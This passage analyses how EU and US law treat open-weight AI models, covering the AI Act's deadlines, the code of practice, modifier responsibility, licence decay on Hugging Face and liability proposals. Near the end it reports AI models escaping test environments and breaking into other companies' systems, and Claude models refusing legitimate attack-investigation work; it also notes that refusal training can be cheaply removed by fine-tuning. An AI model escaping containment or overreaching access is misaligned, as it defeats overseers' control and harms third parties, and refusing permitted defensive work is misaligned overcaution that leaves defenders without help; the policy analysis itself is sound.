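The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but a provider that placed a model on the market before then has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirm this timetable. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B more than a year before the duties began, so it has until August 2027. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has the same deadline for the two duties that apply to it. Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo came out after August 2025 and had to comply from the day of release.

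It is less clear how these rules apply to a model that nobody develops any longer. The European Commission does not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible. Its *General FAQ* adds that a provider may leave gaps in the training summary if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, provided it states and justifies them. Meta can probably produce the documents. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is more awkward because it continues throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission defines to include the model's use.

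The guidelines do not discuss withdrawn models. If Meta took down its Llama 3.1 pages in June 2027, thousands of copies would remain in use. Meta placed the model on the market, which in law means making it available for the first time, in 2024, and it cannot undo that. Read literally, the guidelines would require Meta to assess the risks of an abandoned model for as long as anyone runs it. The Commission seems unlikely to insist on that and might settle for the documents and one final risk assessment.

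The same definition also affects models still in development, because the Commission counts everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. A company that released a model in early 2025 and fine-tuned it in 2026 could therefore argue that the new version also has until August 2027, however much better it is. WSGR Data Advisor's August 2026 law-firm note, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, advises providers to work out which timetable applies to each model.

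### The Code of Practice and open weights

The Act states its duties in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, provides more detail. Independent experts wrote it, and Yoshua Bengio was one of its chairs. Providers that sign and follow the code have a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

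The safety chapter's pre-release requirements suit open-weight models well. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarizes them. The provider writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the precautions for each, and confirms it at least two weeks before launch. It tests the model, including with experts who try to make it misbehave, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for abilities the tests missed and for safeguards that users may circumvent. Before release, it sends a report on these steps to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

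The provider of a closed model can revise its decision to go ahead. Under the code, if the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the provider should restrict use, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. The provider of an open-weight model cannot do any of this to copies that others hold, so its safety margin has to cover everything that people may later do with the weights. The code's reasoning therefore implies a larger margin for open-weight models, although the code does not prescribe one.

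Several of the mitigations in the chapter, including continuous monitoring and phased access, also assume that the provider runs the model. Once the weights are public, a provider can apply these two only on its own service.

Providers can monitor open-weight models less closely after release, but they can still collect users' feedback, pay people who find flaws, and watch code repositories and social media, as the chapter suggests. Providers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including variants with minimal safeguards. The code accepts public distribution of the model as one way to do this, so open release meets the requirement almost automatically.

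The code's security chapter requires providers to protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish or delete them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. Once Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, a signatory with a less capable closed model no longer had to protect it under this chapter. The exemption is reasonable if a thief would gain nothing new, but it lets the developer of the strongest open-weight model set the capability level at which other companies' security duties begin, even if that developer has not signed the code.

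The loss of contact with users harms incident reporting most. Signatories must report serious incidents to the regulators quickly, for example within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure. If a criminal group used a private copy of an open-weight model to shut down a city's water supply, the provider would have no record of the group's requests and might learn of its model's part from a newspaper months later, or never. The provider can promise to report the incidents it hears of and ask the companies that host its model to pass on what they see. The Commission also counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, which has no meaning for weights that are already public.

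### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path with AI. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also includes Anthropic, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI or Thinking Machines Lab. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest of the code for "overreach".

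Of the companies behind the six large open-weight models compared earlier, only Amazon has signed the EU code. OpenAI, which released gpt-oss, has also signed, so publishing weights does not prevent a company from signing. According to 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, Meta did sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but the Chinese developers did not. The article also warns that Chinese models with 70 billion or more parameters carry the full systemic-risk duties whether or not they are open. The Act contains no such test. The difference matters for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but falls below the compute threshold.

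A company that refuses to sign the code still has the same duties. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may also treat a signatory's commitments as a reason to reduce a fine.

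### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. An evaluation could keep an open-weight model out of circulation only if it took place before release.

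The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight developer could easily answer the question about evaluator access but would have a poor answer on monitoring.

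The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It wrote to developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored its informal enquiries. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, declined to name the recipients, so it is unclear whether they include Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.AI.

By early December there was no public sign of a fine, a recall or a formal investigation against any of those four companies. The Commission has openly pressed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, for more detail on recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.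 A long period helps with open-weight models, whose misuse may come to light years after release.

A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the Commission recalled Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI could take down the model's page and stop serving it in Europe, and European hosts might do the same, but private copies would keep working.

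The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has called the enforcement inadequate (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

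The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the duties described here in place. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after enforcement began, the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. High-risk systems are a separate category of AI products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, so their delay gives providers of general-purpose models no extra time. The release lists the documentation, copyright and training-summary duties as before.

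### Too narrow or too generous

Developers can fairly complain that the exemption gives them little. It spares them from preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative. They lose even that if they charge large companies for a licence, which is one of the few ways to earn money directly from published weights. The exemption also ends abruptly at the compute threshold. Inkling is just above it and cannot qualify under any licence, while the similarly capable Inkling-Small is almost certainly eligible if its licence passes the test.

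A young company above the threshold faces duties that the drafters designed for a few very large ones. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the code wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the safety chapter. CCIA Europe, an industry group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, still called the code a disproportionate burden (Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*). That complaint is less persuasive coming from companies of that size, and Google and Amazon later signed the code.

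For safety, the exemption lifts the wrong duties. It waives technical documentation on the grounds that an open release is already transparent, but the weights don't show how the developer trained and tested the model or what the tests found. The Commission keeps the duty covering training data for this reason, which applies equally to test results. Lifting the duty to appoint a representative is also questionable. DeepSeek is in China, and because its R1 model qualifies for the exemption, it need not name anyone in the EU whom the AI Office can contact about that model. Yet R1 is more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, which gets no exemption.

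Uuk reports that three non-profit groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results. Open weights make the test results easier to check, because any laboratory with enough hardware can repeat the tests. There is also some evidence that open developers take the remaining duties more seriously than others do. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed training summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions.

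The safety objection is the stronger of the two for models just below the threshold, and meeting it would take developers little extra work. Meta and DeepSeek already publish long technical papers with their models. If the EU required these papers to include the results of misuse tests and name a contact in the EU, a company that had run the tests would need to add only a few pages. The requirement would also expose any company that had not run them.

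## Who is responsible for a modified or rehosted model

The duties in the EU's AI Act fall on a model's provider, and for Llama 3.1 405B as released, that is Meta. But people retrain open-weight models, combine them and run them for others, so the version that causes harm may be several steps removed from Meta's release. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute, and almost no modifications do. Developers can attach licence terms to their models, but these are often no longer visible after a model has been modified once or twice. Lawmakers have not agreed on who should pay when a modified model causes harm.

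### The actors and what each controls

Suppose a Dutch software firm fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B to answer insurance claims and uploads the result to Hugging Face. A cloud company runs the new version and sells access to it, and an insurer connects the model to its customer records. Meta, the software firm, Hugging Face, the cloud company and the insurer now each have some control over what happens.

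| Actor | In the example | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Meta | Training, tests before release, documentation, the decision to publish | Later changes and uses |
| Downstream modifier | The software firm | The new training data, tests of the changed version, what its page discloses | The original training data |
| Repository | Hugging Face | What a page shows about a model's origin, checks on uploaded files, access to downloads | What people do with the file |
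| Host | The cloud company | Customers, filters, logs | How others trained and altered the model |
| Deployer | The insurer | The data and tools the model can reach, and which actions need a person's approval | How others trained and altered the model |

The table partly follows *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of Drupal, a widely used program for running websites. The essay points out that a model only produces outputs. If the insurer's model writes a command to delete a customer's file, the insurer's software determines whether the command runs and whether anyone can undo it.

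One organisation can have several of these roles. An insurer that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers is both host and deployer, so it must handle security, monitoring and filtering itself. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, warns that such a company may also lack an indemnity, which is a supplier's promise to cover losses if the model's answers infringe a copyright or harm someone. A commercial host may offer some contractual protection.

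### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not define when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the result. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion for such a change, the Commission uses compute: the modification must have taken more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B:

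3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens. Someone modifying the model would therefore have to train it on about another 5.2 trillion tokens to become a provider.

| Further training of Llama 3.1 405B | Compute | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.0001% |
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.02% |
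| 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 2% |
| 5.2 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 100% |

The first row is equivalent to 10,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each. Training the model on that many examples to comply with dangerous requests would use about a millionth of the compute that would make someone a provider. Other changes need almost no training, such as merging, which combines the weights of two or more existing models.

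The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more harshly. It also expects a modification above the limit to involve a lot of new data, which makes the copyright duties relevant, and to change the risks in ways the original provider could not foresee. These are good reasons to regulate large modifications, but they do not show that small ones are harmless. A modified model's safety depends largely on what the modifier trained it to do, which compute does not measure. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently exceed the limit and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

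Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that a small modification that removes a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk. But the guidelines give no example of this, and a modifier who reads them would reasonably conclude that small changes create no duties.

The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot foresee the effects of modifications above the line, so presumably it can be expected to foresee the effects of those below it. Meta's risk assessment for a model with systemic risk should then cover the possibility that someone cheaply removes its refusal training. This fits the EU code of practice, which encourages open-weight developers to warn downstream users of risks, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. But DeepSeek-R1 is below the compute threshold, so if someone removes its refusal training, neither DeepSeek nor the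 modifier has to assess the result.

A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

A separate rule applies when a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier then becomes a provider at a third of the EU's general threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Meta had kept its training figures secret, someone modifying Llama 3.1 405B could have taken on a provider's duties after training it on about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion.

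### Derivatives of Llama 3.1 405B

Nous Research, an American AI company, published Hermes 3 405B in mid-August 2024, about 23 days after Meta released the original, Llama 3.1 405B. To become a provider, Nous would have had to use a third of the computation of the original training, which would have taken Meta's 16,000 chips the same 23 days. Nous would have needed to run a cluster as large as Meta's from the day of the release, so Hermes 3 must be below the threshold. Its safety behaviour still matters, because Nous trained it to follow very closely the instructions of whoever runs it.

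The non-profit research institute Ai2 released Tülu 3 405B in January 2025. Ai2 started from Meta's pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has no refusal training, so Tülu 3's safety behaviour is largely Ai2's work. Reaching the compute threshold in the six months between the two releases would have taken about 2,000 H100 chips running continuously. Post-training projects normally use far less, so Tülu 3 is almost certainly below the threshold too.

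Nvidia made the largest changes to the model. For Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, published in April 2025, it cut the parameters from 405 billion to 253 billion and retrained the smaller model. Because a smaller model uses less compute per token, Nvidia would have had to train on about 8.4 trillion tokens to cross the compute threshold, more than half of what Meta used for the original. Nvidia could have afforded this, but restoring the quality of a cut-down model normally takes a small fraction of that data.

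The Commission would therefore probably not treat any of these three organisations as a provider based on compute alone. This seems wrong for Nemotron Ultra, which differs from Llama 3.1 405B in size and structure and carries Nvidia's brand. Nvidia also knows far better than Meta how the model behaves. Meta must document the original, but no one has to document Nvidia's changes. A better rule would also cover anyone who publishes a modified version of a very capable model under their own name, and would require a short description of the changes and their effect on safety.

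### When a developer excludes the EU

A developer can try to avoid the AI Act by prohibiting use of its model in Europe. Under the guidelines, a developer that releases a model outside the EU still becomes its provider once another company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including for such products. If it has, the company that brings the product to Europe counts as the model's provider.

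Suppose a developer in Singapore publishes a large model under a licence that prohibits all use in the EU, and a firm in Lyon builds a tutoring app on it anyway. The firm becomes the model's provider and must publish a summary of the training content, although it has never seen that content. If the model poses systemic risk, the firm must also assess and reduce that risk. A small firm could hardly comply, so in practice these duties push it towards another model.

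An exclusion of the EU has to be complete to shift responsibility away from the original developer. Meta's terms for Llama 4, published in April 2025, denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. But they could still use products that others had built with those models, so Meta would probably remain the provider once such a product reached the EU.

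If a student in Lyon just downloads the Singapore model and posts a copy on a European server, there may be no one responsible for it. The student did not develop the model or build it into a product, and so meets neither the definition of a provider nor the rule for product makers. The developer has excluded Europe and is not the provider there either.

### Use policies, licences and model cards

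Since EU law places few duties on modifiers, much depends on the conditions that developers attach to their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, a page that describes a model's abilities and limits, and 85% stated a licence. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Three quarters of the cards contained some safety information, but this was often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer had tested. More popular models were not better documented.

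Even a published use policy may not bind anyone. Chae and colleagues explain that permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which 61.4% of the models use, take effect without the user's agreement. A use policy needs that agreement, and American courts are sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. A permissive licence also grants the freedom that a use policy tries to restrict. The Chinese company Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a separate usage policy on its website, but the model cards do not mention the policy. Copyright is another weakness, because it protects human authorship and so may not cover a model's weights.

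Llama's licence avoids some of these problems because it includes the use policy and Meta requires users to accept it on its download pages. People still don't follow all its terms. For example, Nous Research's model appears on Hugging Face as "Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-405B", which on a literal reading breaks the rule that the names of derived models begin with "Llama". If Meta doesn't enforce a term whose breach is this easy to see, it is unlikely to enforce the terms on uses it cannot observe.

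Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long restrictions on harmful use remain visible as people build on each other's models. They collected 2,142,823 model repositories from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from. From these they selected 1,916 original models with such restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification. They used a program to classify each licence. In a test on 200 licences that people had checked, 96% of the licences it flagged contained restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that contained them.

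The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, which leaves about a fifth after three. Xu and colleagues also found that an outsider could tell from public information whether any restrictions applied for 38% of models one step from the original, 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon", because from there on at least 80% of models lack sufficient evidence. The first-step result seems more important, because most derivatives are only a few steps from their original, and even among direct descendants the status of 62% was unclear.

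If the Dutch firm's page failed to mention Meta's licence, the licence would still apply, but an insurer that wanted to comply might not know it existed. Such gaps are common. In the survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36% of those who publish models and 22% of those who use them said missing links to earlier models made it harder to trace a model's origins. The paper attributes the rarity of such tracing to incomplete documentation rather than to a lack of interest.

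To test whether openness itself causes the loss, Xu and colleagues compared the models with PyPI, a public library of Python software packages, scoring its licences from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strict). Starting from strictly licensed packages, they found that the average score fell to 0.42 after two steps and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42. Software packages explicitly reference the packages they depend on, whereas a fine-tuned model contains its parent's abilities without any automatic record of its parent's terms. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the PyPI score measures how strict a licence is, while the measure for models is whether anyone can tell which terms apply.

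Xu and colleagues then simulated rules that Hugging Face could adopt. If models with unclear terms inherited those of their parents, the horizon would not move until the platform enforced the rule for more than half of those models. Reaching deep into the family trees would take nearly complete enforcement, because many models have no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every uploader to declare terms worked better. At 75% enforcement, it moved the horizon from 7 steps to an average of 19.8, although results varied widely between simulations. Part of this gain is artificial, because the simulation labelled a model "restrictive" whenever no ancestor had clear terms, regardless of what its developer had intended.

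Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache 2.0 license with a use policy, standard wording for such policies, and a "safety card" that records which other models influenced a model's training and how it behaves under realistic misuse. They acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult and suggest consent steps at download, user reports and platform penalties. Consent steps would not affect anyone who gets a copy elsewhere, and a developer with a broad use policy could lose the EU's open-source exemption. The safety card is the most promising part because it would be useful even if nobody went to court. The Dutch firm and the insurer both need that information to test their own products properly.

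### Who pays for harm

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent their models, and other people's derivatives of them, from creating an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The original developer would have remained responsible for a derivative unless someone else's fine-tuning reached a separate compute threshold. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, reaching it would take fine-tuning on about 12 trillion tokens.

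More recent proposals in Congress also target developers. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

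Liability for a model's unintended actions would not obviously cover a fraudster's use of an open-weight model to write false bank letters, because the model does exactly what he intended. It would more clearly cover a case where an insurer told its model to check a claim and the model broke into a hospital's computers to find the patient's file. But if a Dutch firm had fine-tuned the insurer's model and made it more reckless, it would be hard to justify holding Meta liable for the whole loss.

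The opposing view is that each party should be responsible for what it controls. dri.es compares open-weight models with Drupal, whose code anyone can use to run a fraudulent website. The site's owner is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for properly handling security flaws in its code. Similarly, a model's developer should answer for its testing and its decision to release, a product builder for the permissions it grants, and a user for deliberate misuse. The essay also warns that rules only the largest companies can satisfy would protect them from competition. Ai2, for instance, could not insure itself against everything strangers might do with Tülu 3.

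One of the essay's comparisons is less favourable to developers. In many American states, courts can hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, because the bar could see the danger and refuse to serve. An open-weight developer never sees its users, which supports the essay's argument. But if its tests before release showed that a cheap modification would let the model help with a serious attack, the developer could also foresee the danger and decide not to publish. The essay accepts that for a model which made catastrophic harm much easier, the release could be the last time anyone had meaningful control.

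The two sides therefore agree more about catastrophic harm than about fraud and other common crimes. For common crimes, basing responsibility on control is fairer to developers but may leave victims with nobody to sue, because the person who modified the model may be anonymous and the criminal may be abroad. A reasonable compromise would hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen through competent testing before release, including tests of cheap modifications. Developers that tested properly and found no serious danger would not be liable for what others later did with the model.

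The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers much more. As introduced, the bill would exempt them from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer whose testing was careless but not reckless could still qualify. Developers could also satisfy the publication conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

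The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discuss the resulting gaps and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved. Part of the gap will close on 9 December 2026, when the EU's revised Product Liability Directive begins to cover newly marketed products, including software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restrictions on access to open-weight models but argues that, following the directive's logic, commercial distributors should bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm.

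The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. This test has no compute threshold. If the Dutch firm sold its version of Llama 3.1 405B after that date and it injured someone, a court could hold the firm liable as the manufacturer, even though the AI Act guidelines would not treat the firm as a provider.

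## How the United States treats open-weight developers

American governments have mostly encouraged developers to publish weights, and no American law in force in late 2026 requires them to get permission first. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and to report on each new model, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The federal government reviews the most advanced models before release but reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. Three proposals in Congress would create a permanent regulator, but they differ on whether a developer should need approval before releasing a model.

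### From monitoring to promotion

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to study models whose weights are widely available. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with warning signs agreed in advance, and restrict access to some models if the evidence warranted it.

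The advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, but officials can use what they learn from released models only to restrict later ones. Monitoring therefore protects people only if officials can also test models before release, or if each generation is similar enough to the last that they can predict its risks.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 a month after the NTIA's report. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess risks, adopt safeguards and hire outside auditors. It would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Before training began, a developer would have needed a way to shut the model down completely.

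Open-source developers objected most loudly to the shutdown duty, because they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might delete. By then Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, had narrowed the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's own control, so Meta would not have had to shut down anyone else's copies. The objection to the bill's other duties was stronger, because a developer that had to take reasonable care over other people's derivatives might well have decided not to publish its model at all.

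Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for different reasons. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe happened, and a year later he signed a milder law.

Federal policy moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that American open models could become the world's standard in business and research, which would give them geopolitical value. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It said the government should help start-ups and universities get computing power and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan also called for testing advanced models for national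 security risks but did not make publication depend on the results.

### State duties for a developer that publishes weights

SB 53, the law that Newsom signed, neither requires developers to be able to shut down their models nor bans them from releasing dangerous ones. While it was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as part of a move away from SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability, and towards transparency. The law defines deployment to include giving others a model to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. Large developers have nearly the same duties for open and closed models, but some of those duties achieve less once the weights are public.

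| Duty under SB 53 | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Applies before and after release | Applies, but most of its practical effect comes before release |
| Publish a report on each new model, with a summary of the risk assessment | Due by the day of release | Due by the day the weights appear |
| Secure the weights against theft | Applies as long as the developer keeps them private | Ends on publication, because the law covers only unreleased weights |
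| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The developer can find incidents in its own records | The developer depends on hosts, victims and the press |
| Report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use | Applies | Applies, including before publication |

The framework matters most for open weights because it must explain how the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the developer sets the standard. For example, if Meta's framework promised to test a version without refusal training before publishing weights, and Meta skipped that test, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Meta could legally publish without the test if its framework never mentioned one.

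Incident reporting works as poorly for open models in the United States as it does under the EU's code of practice, because the developer cannot see what people do with private copies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with federal proposals, notes that even for closed models, the state laws count unauthorised access to the weights as a critical incident only if it leads to actual harm.

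The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law and would have barred releases that posed certain risks. That would have been the most useful rule for open weights because it applied before publication. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and its law takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two laws with a newer one in Illinois and describes all three as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

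These laws may cover few open-weight models, if any. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so Meta would have had to pre-train it on about 400 trillion tokens to cross the 10^26 threshold, almost nine times as many as Thinking Machines Lab used for Inkling. Reinforcement learning might account for some of the remaining compute, so outsiders cannot be sure whether the model crossed the threshold, and Meta has no legal reason to tell them if it didn't.

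SB 53 may also cover some companies that only modify other people's models. The law adds the compute of the original training run to that of later fine-tuning. Read literally, it would treat a firm that slightly fine-tuned a published model above the threshold as having trained such a model itself, and the firm would owe a public report. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, small modifications create no duties. California may not have intended this result, and a court could decide that a developer is responsible only for the compute it used itself. California will have to settle the question as it puts the law into practice, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the choices it makes in doing so will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

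### The federal review and its exemption for open models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Roll Call (2026), it set up voluntary reviews in which federal agencies examine new frontier models (the most advanced ones). The White House then drew up a framework for the reviews, which focus on cybersecurity, and went through it with staff from large technology companies on 4 August.

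The next day, citing three anonymous sources, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would cover the leading products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but no open-weight models. Their report did not limit the exemption to American open models, although the administration most wants to encourage those. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covers.

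The exemption is valuable because the reviews are less voluntary in practice than under the order's terms. Conner calls the system de facto licensing, and Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's approach as effectively requiring approval before release. A company that refuses a review may face export controls or some other intervention. If the press reports are right, a developer can avoid both the review and these consequences by publishing its weights, the only form of release it cannot reverse.

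Supporters of the exemption have two arguments. According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, the administration wants to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technological race to China, and open models do not yet match the best American closed ones. The gap in ability is a good reason to examine most open models less closely. But a rule based on capability would also spare the weaker models, and it would still cover a future open model that was as strong as the closed ones under review.

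Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more broadly that rules penalising open-weight developers would favour a few closed providers at home and leave the world market for open models to other countries. It also argues that open models are easier for outsiders to examine and can do defensive work that closed models refuse. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's Claude models refused much of the work of investigating the break-in because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened.

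The episode is good evidence that defenders need access to capable open models, but not that the government should leave such models untested. GLM-5.2 would have been just as useful to Hugging Face if an agency had examined it for two weeks before its release. A review harms open developers only if it is slow, expensive or likely to end in a refusal, and such a review would harm a small company more than Meta or Amazon.

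MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed export controls and other restrictions that some officials wanted to place on Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that the campaign went too far when open models were also exempted from safety review, because the risks of ordinary use do not depend on how a company releases its model.

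MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test environment, and the model then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after releasing the model to the public. It was already planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported exemption, publishing them would have freed version 1.2 from the review that applied to version 1.1. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, but it did not break into anyone else's systems.

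MacCarthy is persuasive about accidents of this kind. A company that uses an open model to run its software does not want to remove the safeguards, and it benefits if someone has checked whether the model accesses other people's systems without permission. That check is the same whether the developer offers the model for download or as a hosted service.

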